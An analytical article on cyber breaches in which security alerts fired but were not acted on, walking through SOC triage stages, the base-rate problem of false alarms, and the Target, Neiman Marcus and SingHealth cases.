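# Breaches in which security alerts fired but were not recognised as an attack

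## How a security alert becomes a response

Organisations defend their computer networks partly with monitoring tools, which record activity on machines and connections. When something matches a rule or looks unusual, the tools raise an alert, a short message for a person to read. Most alerts are false positives, meaning harmless activity set them off, and intruders set off a few. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that receives and sorts alerts and starts the response. It may be a department of the organisation, an outside contractor or a mix of the two.

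A serious breach can happen even when security tools detect the attacker. At the American retailer Target in 2013, the Singaporean health group SingHealth in 2018 and Ireland's health service in 2021, signs of the intrusion reached people before the worst of the damage, but those people did not treat them as an attack in time. This can happen because of what an alert goes through between the sensor and the moment somebody cuts the intruder off. An invented example shows the stages.

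### One alert, from sensor to containment

At 9:10 on a Tuesday a payroll clerk at a company of 3,000 people opens an emailed invoice. The document starts a hidden command window, which downloads a small program from an unfamiliar website and runs it. The clerk sees a blank page and closes it.

The clerk's laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on the machine, raises alerts, and can stop a process or isolate the machine from the network. Its raw records of programs, logins and connections are called telemetry. By 9:40 the telemetry includes the document, the command window and the download. It also shows that the laptop later requested the list of domain administrators (the accounts that control every computer and user in a Windows network) and logged in to a file server with the clerk's password.

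Only the start of this matches a detection rule, which looks for office documents that open a command window and contact the internet. The SOC therefore receives the name of the rule, the laptop, the user, the time and the file. It receives no record of the login or the request for the list. Technicians ask for such lists every day and clerks log in to file servers, so the company has no rule for either. Both records remain in storage, where someone could look them up, until the company deletes its old logs.

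Software then gives the alert a severity level, which determines the target response time. A common scale runs from P1 (critical) to P5 (minor), according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), a ruling by Britain's data-protection regulator against the outsourcing company Capita. The regulator adds that there is "no defined standard" for rating a given alert, because the rating depends on each organisation's appetite for risk and its knowledge of its own systems. The regulator compared 16 commercial SOC services and found that their target response times for a P2 alert ranged from 15 minutes to four hours, with a mean of a little over one hour. The clerk's alert is rated P3 based on the type of rule, without taking into account that this laptop can reach the bank details of 3,000 employees.

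The alert now joins a queue with alerts from the email filter, the firewall and other tools. Most SOCs collect these in a security information and event management system (SIEM). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the SIEM as the layer for aggregation and correlation. Correlation means linking separate alerts that may come from the same intrusion. It can only link what a tool has already flagged or someone has written a rule to find.

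A person then triages the alert, making the first judgment on whether to dismiss it, look further or pass it on, and how urgently. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, do this work. Another survey, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), describes them as sorting alerts into "interesting" and "not-interesting". The analyst works from the alert's entry in the queue and a runbook, a written procedure for that type of alert. For a suspicious document, the steps might be to compare the file with known malware, check whether the EDR blocked it, delete it and scan the laptop. Researchers now test language-model agents on triage too, as in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

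If the analyst thinks an alert is serious, she escalates it, passing it to someone with more authority, skill or time. This may be her only way to act, because Tier 1 analysts typically have little or no authority to take immediate action, according to *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper on a chat assistant for security staff. They open a case and assign it upwards. *SAIBERSOC* (2020), which proposes a way to test SOCs with synthetic attacks, gives Tier 2 the job of comparing the evidence with what is known about attackers, identifying who is responsible and choosing how to contain them. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) also places correlation and containment at Tier 2. Real teams divide the work less strictly, and *SAIBERSOC* itself describes Tier 1 as helping to investigate once it has identified an attack. But under the usual plan, the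 first person with a duty to ask who is behind an alert receives it only after a handoff, a point where work passes from one stage, team or organisation to another.

The Tier 1 analyst hands over a ticket with the alert and a few lines of summary. The next analyst doesn't receive the alerts she closed or anything she looked at but didn't write down. The change of shift is another handoff. *Ask Me Anything* describes a briefing for incoming analysts that covers current investigations, open alerts, ticket numbers and who has which case. An alert closed before the briefing reaches the incoming shift, at best, as an entry in the list of resolved items.

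The last stage is the response. The current American guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from eradication, which includes deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing the holes that let the intruder in. For the payroll clerk, containment means isolating the laptop and locking the account whose password somebody else now has. The technician works from a list of machines and accounts from the investigation, so anything missing from the list stays connected. The technician also needs permission to act. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment,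 and that its contract with an outside SOC specify what the SOC may do on its behalf.

### Whether the alert is correct, and what the intruder wants

An analyst can ask whether the clerk's alert is correct and what someone is trying to do. To answer the second question, she has to infer the attacker's intent from what she has seen so far, because no screen shows it.

Suppose the analyst does her job well. She compares the file with known malware and finds a match, so the alert is correct. She deletes the file, runs a scan that comes back clean, and closes the ticket as a real infection that has been resolved. This takes twelve minutes and completes every step of the runbook. But the person who logged in to the file server at 9:40 is still there, because deleting the file didn't disable the stolen password.

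An analyst can check whether an alert is correct by examining one object, such as a downloaded file, and the check has a clear end point. To work out intent, the analyst would also have to find out what ran on the laptop after the download, which passwords were stored there, where those accounts have logged in since, and what goal would explain the sequence. A request for the list of domain administrators followed by a login to a server suggests lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from the first machine to others, here probably to control the whole network. It could also be a technician fixing the clerk's printer. Finding out might take an afternoon and yield nothing, and the ticket has no field for the answer.

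Microsoft's *Human-operated ransomware attacks* (2020) draws on the company's investigations of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. The attacks often began with common malware that set off several alerts, which staff "triaged as unimportant" and did not investigate thoroughly. Antivirus software frequently stopped the first program, but the attackers then sent a different one or used administrative access to turn the antivirus off.

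Trickbot is Microsoft's clearest example. It began as a tool for stealing banking details, and many organisations treated it as a low priority. The group behind the Ryuk ransomware used existing Trickbot infections to bring in other tools, often Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation product that intruders also use to control compromised machines. Weeks or months could pass between the Trickbot infection and the ransomware. An analyst who dismissed Trickbot as minor banking malware identified the program correctly but missed that it could be used to prepare a ransomware attack. Microsoft sells products that raise such alerts and gives no count of how often staff misjudged them, so its account is better evidence of how this mistake happens than of how common it is.

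Removing one piece of malware also doesn't remove whatever it has already let in. When the authorities disrupted the network behind QakBot, another common forerunner of ransomware, in 2023, the American cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies CISA and the FBI warned that the disruption did nothing about other malware already on victims' computers. The NIST guidance advises responders to look for signs of an incident on other potential targets as well as the known ones, because a superficial search may let the incident "continue indefinitely on other targets". Nelson and colleagues recommend roughly estimating the scope even earlier, while analysts are still deciding whether a suspicious event is an incident. In the example, the ticket is closed before anyone makes that estimate.

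A runbook can include an instruction for the analyst to find out how far an attack has spread, as Capita's did. The ICO could not establish whether anyone did this before staff removed a file, got a clean scan and reconnected a laptop. The intruder still had a foothold elsewhere at the time.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A competent analyst may stop after checking whether an alert is correct, partly because so few alerts are. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

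Suppose a company's tools record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detection rules catch 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, so the SOC receives 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Just under 0.9% of the alerts are true, and an analyst who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time.

At ten minutes each, 1,009 alerts a day take about 168 hours of work, which requires seven analysts on duty at all times. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated investigation, reports a user study in which analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert. Many false alarms take less time than that, but staffing figures suggest a higher average. The ICO cites industry studies in which a SOC with about 200 alerts a day needs three to five analysts per shift. With three eight-hour shifts, that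 is between 22 and 36 minutes of paid time per alert, though analysts also have other duties.

Stefan Axelsson set out the underlying problem, which he called the base-rate fallacy, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). People judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and forget how rare the thing is that it detects. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

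P(intrusion | alarm) = P(intrusion) × P(alarm | intrusion) ÷ [P(intrusion) × P(alarm | intrusion) + P(no intrusion) × P(alarm | no intrusion)]

When intrusions are very rare, P(no intrusion) is close to 1, so the share of alerts that are true depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. In the illustration, a detector that caught all 10 malicious events would raise that share only from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 8% and reduce the day's work to 18 hours.

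Axelsson used the example of a small site that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 meant that only two in three alarms were real. At one in 1,000, the site would see about 100 false alarms a day, and around 2% of alarms would be real. He expected that operators would no longer care about the alarms at that rate. This was a conjecture based on studies of people who monitor alarms in places such as power stations and paper mills, as he noted that nobody had run experiments on intrusion detection.

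His equations treat each alarm on its own, but several weak alerts about the same machine can add up to strong evidence. SOCs also filter alerts heavily before anyone looks at them, as NIST advises, but many remain. In the data behind *SherAgent*, hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed a person to review them, and more than half of the sampled alerts were of a kind with no precedent to guide the analyst.

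### Four ways to lose a true alert

A true alert can fail to stop an intruder in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

- Nobody sees it. The alert sits in a long queue or on a console that no one watches. Microsoft found ransomware victims whose affected network segments, with their alerts, had no active monitoring.
- Someone sees it and dismisses it, as a false positive or as too trivial to pursue. The arithmetic above makes this a sensible habit on almost any given day.
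- Someone believes it and does not pass it on. A Tier 1 analyst without the authority to isolate a laptop can be entirely right and change nothing. She may want more certainty first, or not know whose job it is.
- Someone acts on it as an isolated fault. This is the payroll clerk's alert: a correct verdict, a clean laptop and an intruder on the file server.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and one breach can contain all four. The staff in Microsoft's account who were unconcerned about Trickbot might belong under dismissal or under isolated faults, depending on whether they cleaned the machine. The distinction still matters when an organisation decides what to fix. More analysts or fewer false alarms would help most with alerts that nobody reads or that tired staff dismiss. A shorter queue also gives more time to an analyst who has already read and believed an alert,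 but she still needs a reason to investigate beyond the flagged file and someone to call.

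## Target, 2013: a malware warning judged not to need follow-up

In late 2013 intruders were copying payment-card details from Target's cash registers. On 30 November a monitoring tool flagged the software they had installed to move the data out, about two days before any of it left. A team in Bangalore read the alerts first and reportedly passed them to the SOC at Target's headquarters in Minneapolis. By the company's account, its staff decided the activity did not call for immediate follow-up, and Target began to investigate only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

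Most of the public detail about those alerts comes from one article by Michael Riley and three colleagues, published in *Bloomberg Businessweek* on 13 March 2014. It quoted mostly unnamed sources, as the Minneapolis Star Tribune pointed out the same day. Other newspapers and the staff of a Senate committee repeated the story, so several matching accounts may all depend on the same few people.

### From a contractor's password to the Justice Department's call

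The intruders got into Target's network with a password they had taken from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that had remote access for billing, contracts and project paperwork. How they got from there to the cash registers is still unclear. They then used two kinds of malware, which Dell SecureWorks described in *Inside a Targeted Point-of-Sale Data Breach* (2014). The first ran on the registers and copied card details from the machine's memory, where they are briefly unencrypted during a sale. The second sent the data out of Target's network.

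The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), put together this sequence from press reports and outside analyses:

- 12 November: the intruders enter Target's network.
- 15 to 28 November: they try out the card-copying program on a small number of registers. By 30 November it is on most of them.
- 27 November: the period of card theft begins.
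- Around 28 November: Target's Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server.
- 30 November: the intruders install three variants of the program that sends data out. A detection tool made by the security company FireEye raises alerts that implicate the same server.
- 2 December: data starts to leave the network. Around midnight the intruders update their program twice, and FireEye raises more alerts.
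- 12 December: the Justice Department contacts Target.
- 15 December: Target has removed most of the malware.
- 19 December: Target confirms the breach, a day after the journalist Brian Krebs reported it.

Intruders stole the details of some 40 million credit and debit cards from Target. In January 2014 the company disclosed that they had also taken personal information, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, on up to 70 million customers. The widely repeated total of 110 million adds the two figures, so it counts anyone in both groups twice. By April 2016 the breach had cost Target $291 million, of which it expected to recover $90 million from insurers, according to Delaware Lawyer (2020).

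According to these dates, the card details spent several days on Target's servers before the intruders sent them out. When FireEye raised its first alerts, the intruders had been collecting card details for about three days but had not yet sent any out. An analyst who isolated the server that weekend might have kept all the data inside the company. After 2 December, a response could still have prevented much of the loss, but not all of it. The intruders took 11 gigabytes over the following two weeks.

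Two different products had also flagged the same server within about two days of each other, a link that alert correlation is supposed to make. The Senate staff mention both detections but do not describe anyone at Target connecting them.

### A generic name and a list of addresses

FireEye labelled the threat "malware.binary", a generic name for a file that the tool had flagged as malicious without matching it to a known malware family. Two security experts who had worked with FireEye's product told Reuters that security staff don't usually get excited about such alerts, because FireEye provides little information about the threat behind them (*Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, Reuters report in The Philadelphia Inquirer).

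The number and severity of the alerts should have counted for more. *Target Ignored Signs of Data Breach*, a post by puddingebola on the technology site Slashdot, quotes a press summary that reported up to five alarms, each at the top of FireEye's severity scale. The upper figure matches the five installations in the Dell SecureWorks analysis, which were three variants on 30 November and two updates a few days later. Staff would have learned little from the top rating if FireEye gave it to every generic alert, and it is unclear how often that happened.

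The tool had also decoded the addresses of the outside servers that were to receive the data. According to the Star Tribune's summary of the *Businessweek* article, the teams in Bangalore and Minneapolis both had them. These addresses are evidence of what the intruder wants, while the name "malware.binary" only helps in judging whether an alert is correct. If a program on an internal server contains the addresses of machines outside the company, it is probably there to send something to them. The obvious next step was to check what data that server held.

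The intruders had made that step harder by disguising the program as a product of BMC Software, a maker of IT management tools, and by sending data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., when shoppers kept Target's network busy. Some of the receiving machines were hacked servers in Miami and Brazil, and an analyst who looked up a Miami address might have seen nothing odd about it.

FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off, according to two people who audited FireEye's role after the breach and spoke to *Businessweek*. The experts who spoke to Reuters said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the tool was known to mistake harmless data for malware and could halt a company's email and web traffic. Target's choice was therefore ordinary, but it meant that a person had to decide whether to act on each detection.

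Automatic deletion would probably have removed the first copies on 30 November, and the Senate staff thought it could have blocked the theft. But the intruders would still have had access to the network and their card-copying program on most of the registers, and within days they were installing new versions of the other program. Each deletion would have delayed them, but removing the intruders would still have required someone to investigate how the program got there.

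### The decision in Minneapolis

Target was better equipped than most retailers. It had set up its SOC in 2008 to watch the network around the clock, and had recently spent $1.6 million on the FireEye tool. According to Dice's summary, *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014), the team in Bangalore documented the intrusion and warned Minneapolis but got no reaction. *Businessweek* interviewed Target security staff, researchers and law-enforcement officials, and none of them could explain why Minneapolis didn't react.

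Headlines at the time used the word "ignored", but Target described its response differently. It first told *Businessweek* that speculating before the final analysis would not be constructive, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Target missed important warnings before security breach*. After the *Businessweek* article came out, Target spokeswoman Molly Snyder issued a statement that began with the "vast number of technical events" the company logs each week, a phrase the Associated Press quoted in *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014). Snyder said a small amount of the criminals' activity had reached the team, who "evaluated and acted upon" it and concluded that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". She added that, with hindsight, the company was investigating whether different judgments might have changed the outcome.

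If the statement is true, somebody read the alert and made a decision about it, so "ignored" is the wrong word. The statement is also compatible with what Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, had told Congress in February, that the company did not know about the breach until 12 December. Staff could have seen the malware and judged it minor without realising that there had been a breach.

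Snyder did not explain what "acted upon" meant, though, and the quoted passages don't mention FireEye or any dates. The staff may have dismissed the alert as false or trivial, or treated it as an isolated fault, perhaps by cleaning one machine. Target was facing dozens of possible lawsuits and had reason to choose its words carefully, but admitting that its staff had seen signs of the intruders and set them aside can't have been in its interest.

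The two experts in the Reuters report found the decision understandable. Shane Shook, an executive at the security company Cylance, said security teams get so many alerts "that they just don't respond to everything". John Strand, who owned the consultancy Black Hills Information Security, thought it unfair to call Target incompetent, since a company of its size probably got hundreds of these alerts a day. When a team gets that many alerts and few are real, dismissing one is nearly always correct.

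Other experts were less forgiving. Mark Lanterman of Computer Forensic Services told the Star Tribune he found it "shocking that it could have been prevented". Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, blamed the company's incident response. He argued that Target would have been much more likely to react with response procedures and a system to make sure staff followed them. Bruce Schneier is a well-known security writer, but his company at the time, Co3 Systems, sold that kind of system, as he said in the post.

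Shook and Strand estimated Target's alert volume from their experience with the product. Robert Goldman, one of Schneier's readers, commented that without the real number everyone was guessing. Even if Target did receive hundreds of alerts a day, that volume explains a dismissal in Bangalore better than one in Minneapolis, because the Bangalore team had already picked these alerts out and passed them on. The SOC in Minneapolis had time to look at each alert properly if Bangalore forwarded only a few a day, but if Bangalore forwarded nearly everything, the handoff added no information and Minneapolis had to sort through the same alerts again. It would also matter how much of its reasoning the Bangalore team included in the warning.

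### The banks' version

Banks and credit unions sued Target over the cost of fraud and replacement cards, and a judge unsealed one of their filings in August 2015. *Court Doc Claims Target Delayed Breach Alerts* (Credit Union Times, 2015) describes the filing, whose account of the alerts is considerably worse for Target. The banks alleged that Target disregarded warnings on 24, 25, 26 and 30 November and 2 December. They also quoted a Target employee who had seen from one alert that somebody was "using a service account" to get into every register in a single store. Service accounts are logins meant for software, so it is suspicious for a person to use one this way.

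If the quotation is accurate, this employee came closer than anyone else to inferring the attacker's intent. The quoted sentence describes what somebody is doing and where, unlike a label such as "malware.binary". Three of the five warnings came before 27 November, when the card theft began, so responding to them might have prevented the theft entirely.

The banks also attributed the failure to Target's "system freeze" from October 2013 to January 2014, which made it harder to change its computer and security systems during its most profitable season. According to the filing, staff put off responding to alerts because of Cyber Monday, the online sales day that fell on 2 December. If so, at least some of them recognised that the alerts needed a response, and a shorter queue of alerts would not have prevented the delay.

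Another allegation was that Target had not fully connected FireEye to the system that generated its alerts, and so missed the one on 2 December. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that staff knew about the alerts and postponed them, unless the two claims concern different alerts. It is also uncertain when Target introduced FireEye. The summary on Slashdot gave the date as May 2013, after months of testing, while the banks' lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2015) that Target installed it in October. If the October date is right, the SOC would have had only a few weeks to learn what the tool's normal output looked like.

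Target strongly denied the allegations, calling them old and "long disputed". No court decided which version was true. In December 2014 Judge Paul Magnuson let the banks' case go ahead because they had "plausibly alleged" that Target disabled security features and failed to heed warning signs, according to PYMNTS in *Target Data Breach Lawsuit Continues*. At that stage a judge considers whether the claims, if true, would amount to a case. Target later settled with the banks.

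The longest investigation with a public outcome considered whether Target should sue its officers and directors. After shareholders demanded action against them, the company appointed a special litigation committee made up of a retired chief justice of Minnesota and a law professor. The committee spent 21 months on the work and interviewed 68 people, according to its *Memorandum of Law of the Special Litigation Committee* (2016). It concluded that suing was not in Target's best interests. Because the committee weighed legal costs, publicity and commercial considerations as well as the facts, its conclusion doesn't settle whether the SOC's decision was reasonable.

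### The Senate staff's missed opportunities

The Senate staff organised their report around the "kill chain", a model that researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven steps:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the victim.
2. Weaponization: the attacker builds a malicious file.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends it, for example by email.
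4. Exploitation: the file runs and takes advantage of a weakness.
5. Installation: it sets up a lasting way in.
6. Command and control: the attacker operates it from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, such as stealing data.

An attacker has to complete every step, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The researchers also wanted defenders to study intrusions from the attacker's point of view, which an analyst can do by asking which step an alert belongs to. A suspicious email belongs to step three and may come to nothing. If a program for sending data out is found on a server deep inside the network, the attacker has probably completed the first six steps and is about to finish the seventh. Under this model, the FireEye alerts were urgent regardless of the name the tool gave the file.

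The staff identified four main points at which Target apparently failed to stop the attack. It gave network access to a contractor with weak security, did not respond to warnings that intruders were installing malware, failed to isolate its most sensitive systems, and did not respond to warnings about the routes the intruders would use to take data out.

Only the second and fourth concern alerts, and both appear to depend on the same FireEye detections. The tool found a program and decoded the addresses inside it. The staff placed the program at one step of the chain and the addresses at another, which makes a single failure look like two. The people in the SOC had one opportunity, which came up again when the intruders updated their software.

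The staff inferred the point about isolation from the result. The intruders reached the registers, so the barriers evidently failed, but the staff acknowledged that they did not know how. Their suggestion that an upload to a server in Russia would presumably have looked suspicious is less convincing, because they also reported that servers in Miami and Brazil received data. Their proposal for a list of approved destinations is stronger, since it would have stopped transfers to unapproved servers in any country without an analyst having to notice them.

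The staff published their report on 26 March 2014, thirteen days after the *Businessweek* article, and did not have Target's forensic findings. They warned that the full story might not be known until the company finished its own examination. In most places they wrote that Target "appears to have failed" to respond, and they allowed that its staff could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alerts often. In their chart of the kill chain, they dropped this caution and wrote that Target missed the warnings. People who use such a model to divide a known disaster into steps also tend to find a missed opportunity at each one, because they already know the outcome.

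Some solid evidence still supports their case about the alerts. Target conceded that its team saw part of the intruders' activity and chose not to pursue it immediately. According to press reports, the tool had also correctly identified the malware and the server it was on before the data left. The reports do not establish how an ordinary analyst in Minneapolis would have interpreted the alert that weekend.

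### Neiman Marcus: 60,000 alerts

The luxury retailer Neiman Marcus also lost card data in 2013, in a breach that set off far more alarms than Target's. *Businessweek* broke this story too, in February 2014, using a 157-page analysis of the breach. The attackers' methods were unrelated to those used at Target, according to WeLiveSecurity's summary, *Neiman Marcus attackers set off 60,000 alerts but went unnoticed* (2014).

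The intruders entered Neiman Marcus's systems on 5 March 2013, according to Scripps News's *Neiman Marcus Missed 60,000 Alerts About Card Hack*. Their malware collected card details from 16 July to 30 October, according to a company statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Debit and credit card details 'scraped' during transactions in stores*. Neiman Marcus first estimated that the malware could have exposed about 1.1 million cards, and the card companies had by then linked about 2,400 of them to fraud.

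The intruders at Neiman Marcus had to reinstall their program on the registers every day, setting off hundreds of alarms each time and nearly 60,000 in total. Staff took them for false positives, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014), a post on a site that tracks data breaches. This may have been partly because the program's name was almost identical to that of the company's real payment software. Like Target, Neiman Marcus had turned off automatic blocking of suspicious programs because it was interfering with legitimate work.

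The company's spokeswoman, Ginger Reeder, told *Businessweek* that the alerts made up about one percent of daily log entries, a figure that Gizmodo repeated in *Neiman Marcus Missed 60,000 Alerts*. Spread evenly over the 107 days of card theft, 60,000 alerts would be about 560 a day, which implies a log of roughly 56,000 entries a day. The percentage may make the oversight seem more excusable than it was, because a log also contains many routine records that nobody expects an analyst to read. The intruders' share of the alerts that staff had to review would be a more useful figure, and it could have been much higher than one percent.

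The number of alerts may also have misled the staff. Target's SOC had perhaps five alarms about an unfamiliar program, while at Neiman Marcus a program with a familiar name set off hundreds a day for more than three months. To anyone who had decided in July that the rule was faulty, each day's alarms would have seemed to confirm it. The repetition was also the best clue available, since genuine payment software does not need reinstalling on the registers every day. To notice this, an analyst would have had to consider the alarms together and ask why they kept recurring.

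## SingHealth, 2018: staff who saw the signs and delayed reporting them

Between 27 June and 4 July 2018 an intruder copied the personal details of almost 1.5 million patients from a database belonging to SingHealth, a public healthcare group in Singapore. Staff at the company that ran SingHealth's computers had noticed unauthorised logins 16 days before the copying began. By 4 July at least one of them was sure they were dealing with an attacker, and said so in a group chat that included the manager responsible for reporting incidents. The company's senior management heard about it on 9 July.

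This breach has a much better public record than Target's. Four days after announcing the attack, the government convened a Committee of Inquiry. Richard Magnus, a retired chief district judge, chaired it, and the other members were the chairman of a cybersecurity company, a healthcare executive and a trade-union official, according to MDDI's *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a notice from Singapore's digital ministry. The minister in charge of cybersecurity told Parliament in MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019) that the committee heard 37 witnesses over 22 days.

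The Committee published a 454-page report on 10 January 2019. A law blog reprinted its executive summary, which gives the sequence of events and the main findings, as *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019). Tham (2019) reports in *Probe report on SingHealth data breach points to basic failings* that the Committee had also given the minister a longer, "top secret" report on the attacker's identity and methods and on the weaknesses in SingHealth's systems. Outsiders can therefore check the findings about the staff, some of whom testified in public, more easily than those about the attacker.

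### Ten months in the network

SingHealth owned its patient records system, but a separate company, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), ran and secured it. IHiS was also responsible for responding to and reporting security incidents. Healthcare staff's computers connected to the patient database through intermediate machines called Citrix servers.

The intruder got into the network around 23 August 2017, most likely through phishing. From December 2017 to June 2018, the intruder moved through the network and took over many user and administrator accounts, including domain administrator accounts. The intruder also gained control of Citrix servers at Singapore General Hospital and, from May 2018, tried unsuccessfully to reach the database from them.

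IHiS staff first noticed these attempts in June. The dates come from the Committee's summary.

| Date in 2018 | What the intruder did | Who noticed or learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 12 and 13 June | Logged in to Citrix servers without authorisation and tried to enter the database | IT administrators at IHiS |
| 26 June | Made similar attempts and obtained a working login for the database | IT administrators, who noticed the attempts but not the stolen login |
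| 27 June | Began copying patient records | Nobody at IHiS |
| 4 July | Was still querying the database when administrators cut the queries off | An administrator of the records system, then colleagues |
| 9 July | Had made no successful query since 4 July | Senior management at IHiS |
| 10 July | Still had no access to the records | The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), SingHealth's senior management and the health ministry |
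| 19 July | Carried out further malicious activity in the network | IHiS and the CSA, which were by then investigating together |

On 20 July IHiS stopped staff from browsing the web on SingHealth's network, and the suspicious activity ended. The public learned of the breach the same day.

The intruder had taken patients' names, national identity numbers, addresses, dates of birth, gender and race. For about 159,000 patients, the intruder had also taken records of the medicines they received as outpatients. The intruder did not take diagnoses, test results or doctors' notes. The intruder had specifically and repeatedly looked up the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong.

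The Ministry of Health's first public account, *SingHealth's IT System Target of Cyberattack*, begins on 4 July, when database administrators detected unusual activity and "acted immediately to halt the activity". The administrators did act quickly that day, but the account leaves out the previous three weeks, in which IHiS staff had seen the intruder trying to get in. Most of what the Committee criticised in the response happened in those three weeks and in the five days after the queries stopped.

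### The logins in June

The administrators at IHiS could infer what the intruder wanted more easily than staff at Target, who had to work it out from an alert with a generic name and a list of addresses. At IHiS, someone without authorisation was logging in to the machines that led to the patient database and then trying to log in to the database itself, so the intruder probably wanted patient records.

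On the first day, the login attempts could have had an innocent explanation, such as a colleague testing a tool with an old password. This was less likely by 13 June, after three consecutive days of attempts. Bruce Liang, the chief executive of IHiS, made a similar point in his evidence to the Committee (The Online Citizen, 2018). He accepted that staff might not have known immediately whether the attempts were deliberate, but thought it should have become clearer as they investigated between 12 and 26 June. He thought they should have classified the attempts as a security incident before 26 June, the day the intruder obtained a working login.

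The Committee commended several administrators for their vigilance. Between them they had noticed the unauthorised logins, the failed attempts on the database, software that should not have been there and, later, the suspicious queries. But they could not connect these findings with the way a skilled attacker works. They did not know the company's security policies well or realise that the matter needed to be reported to the CSA, and IHiS had no framework for them to report incidents. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted testimony that staff had little or no training in how to report incidents.

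So the administrators kept investigating the logins. That is a reasonable way for technicians to handle a technical problem, but it can go on for a long time because there are always more logs to check. They had no rule that three days of attempts on the patient database was enough reason to call someone.

A report in mid-June might have made a large difference. IHiS kept an open network connection from the Citrix servers to the database for administrative tools and custom applications. The Committee found that the connection was unnecessary and that the intruder used it to make the queries. IHiS's procedure also required administrators to use two-factor authentication when they logged in to these servers, but IHiS had left open other routes that required only a password. Someone with enough authority could have ordered staff to close the connection and the other routes within the 16 days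 before the copying began.

Closing one connection might only have delayed the intruder, who held domain administrator accounts and had several other footholds. The Committee thought the intruder had probably obtained the database login through a coding flaw in the records software. IHiS had known about some of the other weaknesses since early 2017, when a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) found weak administrator passwords and poor separation between critical servers and the rest of the network. The Committee found that IHiS had mismanaged the work to fix them.

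The people who would have received an earlier report might also have missed its significance. According to the Committee, members of the security department, the computer emergency response team and senior management were, like the administrators, "unable to fully appreciate the security implications" of what staff had found. A senior manager who heard about some odd logins on 13 June might have asked the same people to keep looking. Senior managers did hear on 9 July and took the matter to the CSA the next day, but by then they knew that someone had been querying the patient database, which was much stronger evidence than anything the administrators had in June.

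### Two people with a duty to report

Two people were responsible for incident response and reporting at SingHealth. Ernest Tan, a senior manager in the security department at IHiS, was the security incident response manager. Wee Jia Huo was the information security officer for the SingHealth "cluster", as Singapore calls a group of public healthcare institutions. The Committee found that both misunderstood what a security incident was and when they should report one.

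The Committee recommended that the response plan state clearly that an *attempt* to compromise a system is a reportable incident, and that it include wide-ranging examples. This suggests that not everyone had understood that attempts counted, although the Committee's summary does not spell out the mistake. Under a rule that counts only successful break-ins, the failed logins of 11 to 13 June were not an incident, and staff would have had nothing to report until an attacker had broken in, which reporting was supposed to prevent.

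Tan also had personal reasons for waiting, which he described to the Committee. Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018) quoted him as having thought, "If I report the matter, what do I get?" He expected that more people would chase him for updates and that he would then have to find more information to give them.

On 4 July Lee, a colleague whom HRD's *SingHealth cyber-attack inquiry* described as a junior engineer, wrote in the team's group chat that they really needed to escalate. He thought someone had got into the patient database, and added, "attack is going on right now... attacker is already in our network". By then the team knew about attempts to access 100,000 patient records. Tan did not reply immediately. On 6 July he wrote, "Once we escalate to management, there will be no day, no night." He told the Committee that his mother had gone into hospital that day, which added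 to his strain.

By his own account, Tan was thinking about the consequences of reporting the warning signs, although HRD wrote that he had decided to ignore them. The Committee agreed that he delayed because he expected more pressure on himself and his team once management knew. It added that staff may have been reluctant to report because they believed a false alarm would reflect badly on them.

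Suppose, as an invented example, that a manager in Tan's position thinks there is a one-in-five chance that some odd logins are the work of an intruder. For the organisation, a 20% chance of losing its patient database is more than enough to justify waking people up. For the manager, a report means late nights whether or not the intruder is real, and an 80% chance of having raised a false alarm. If the intruder is real, most of the harm falls on patients he will never meet. He might therefore decide to wait another day even if he is quite good at estimating the odds.

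This no longer explains much by 4 July, because Lee had told him that the attack was real. Mothership's account implies that Tan had already decided not to report before that message, but not how long before, so it is hard to know how much his fear of extra work contributed to the delay in June. That delay probably did far more harm. The administrators ended the successful queries on 4 July, so all the stolen records had gone by the time Tan sent the message that made the headlines.

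The later delay was still dangerous because the intruder remained in the network and nobody at IHiS could be sure on 4 July that the new defences would hold. A joint investigation with the CSA could have started several days before the night of 10 July. Patients might also have learned sooner that the intruder had their identity numbers.

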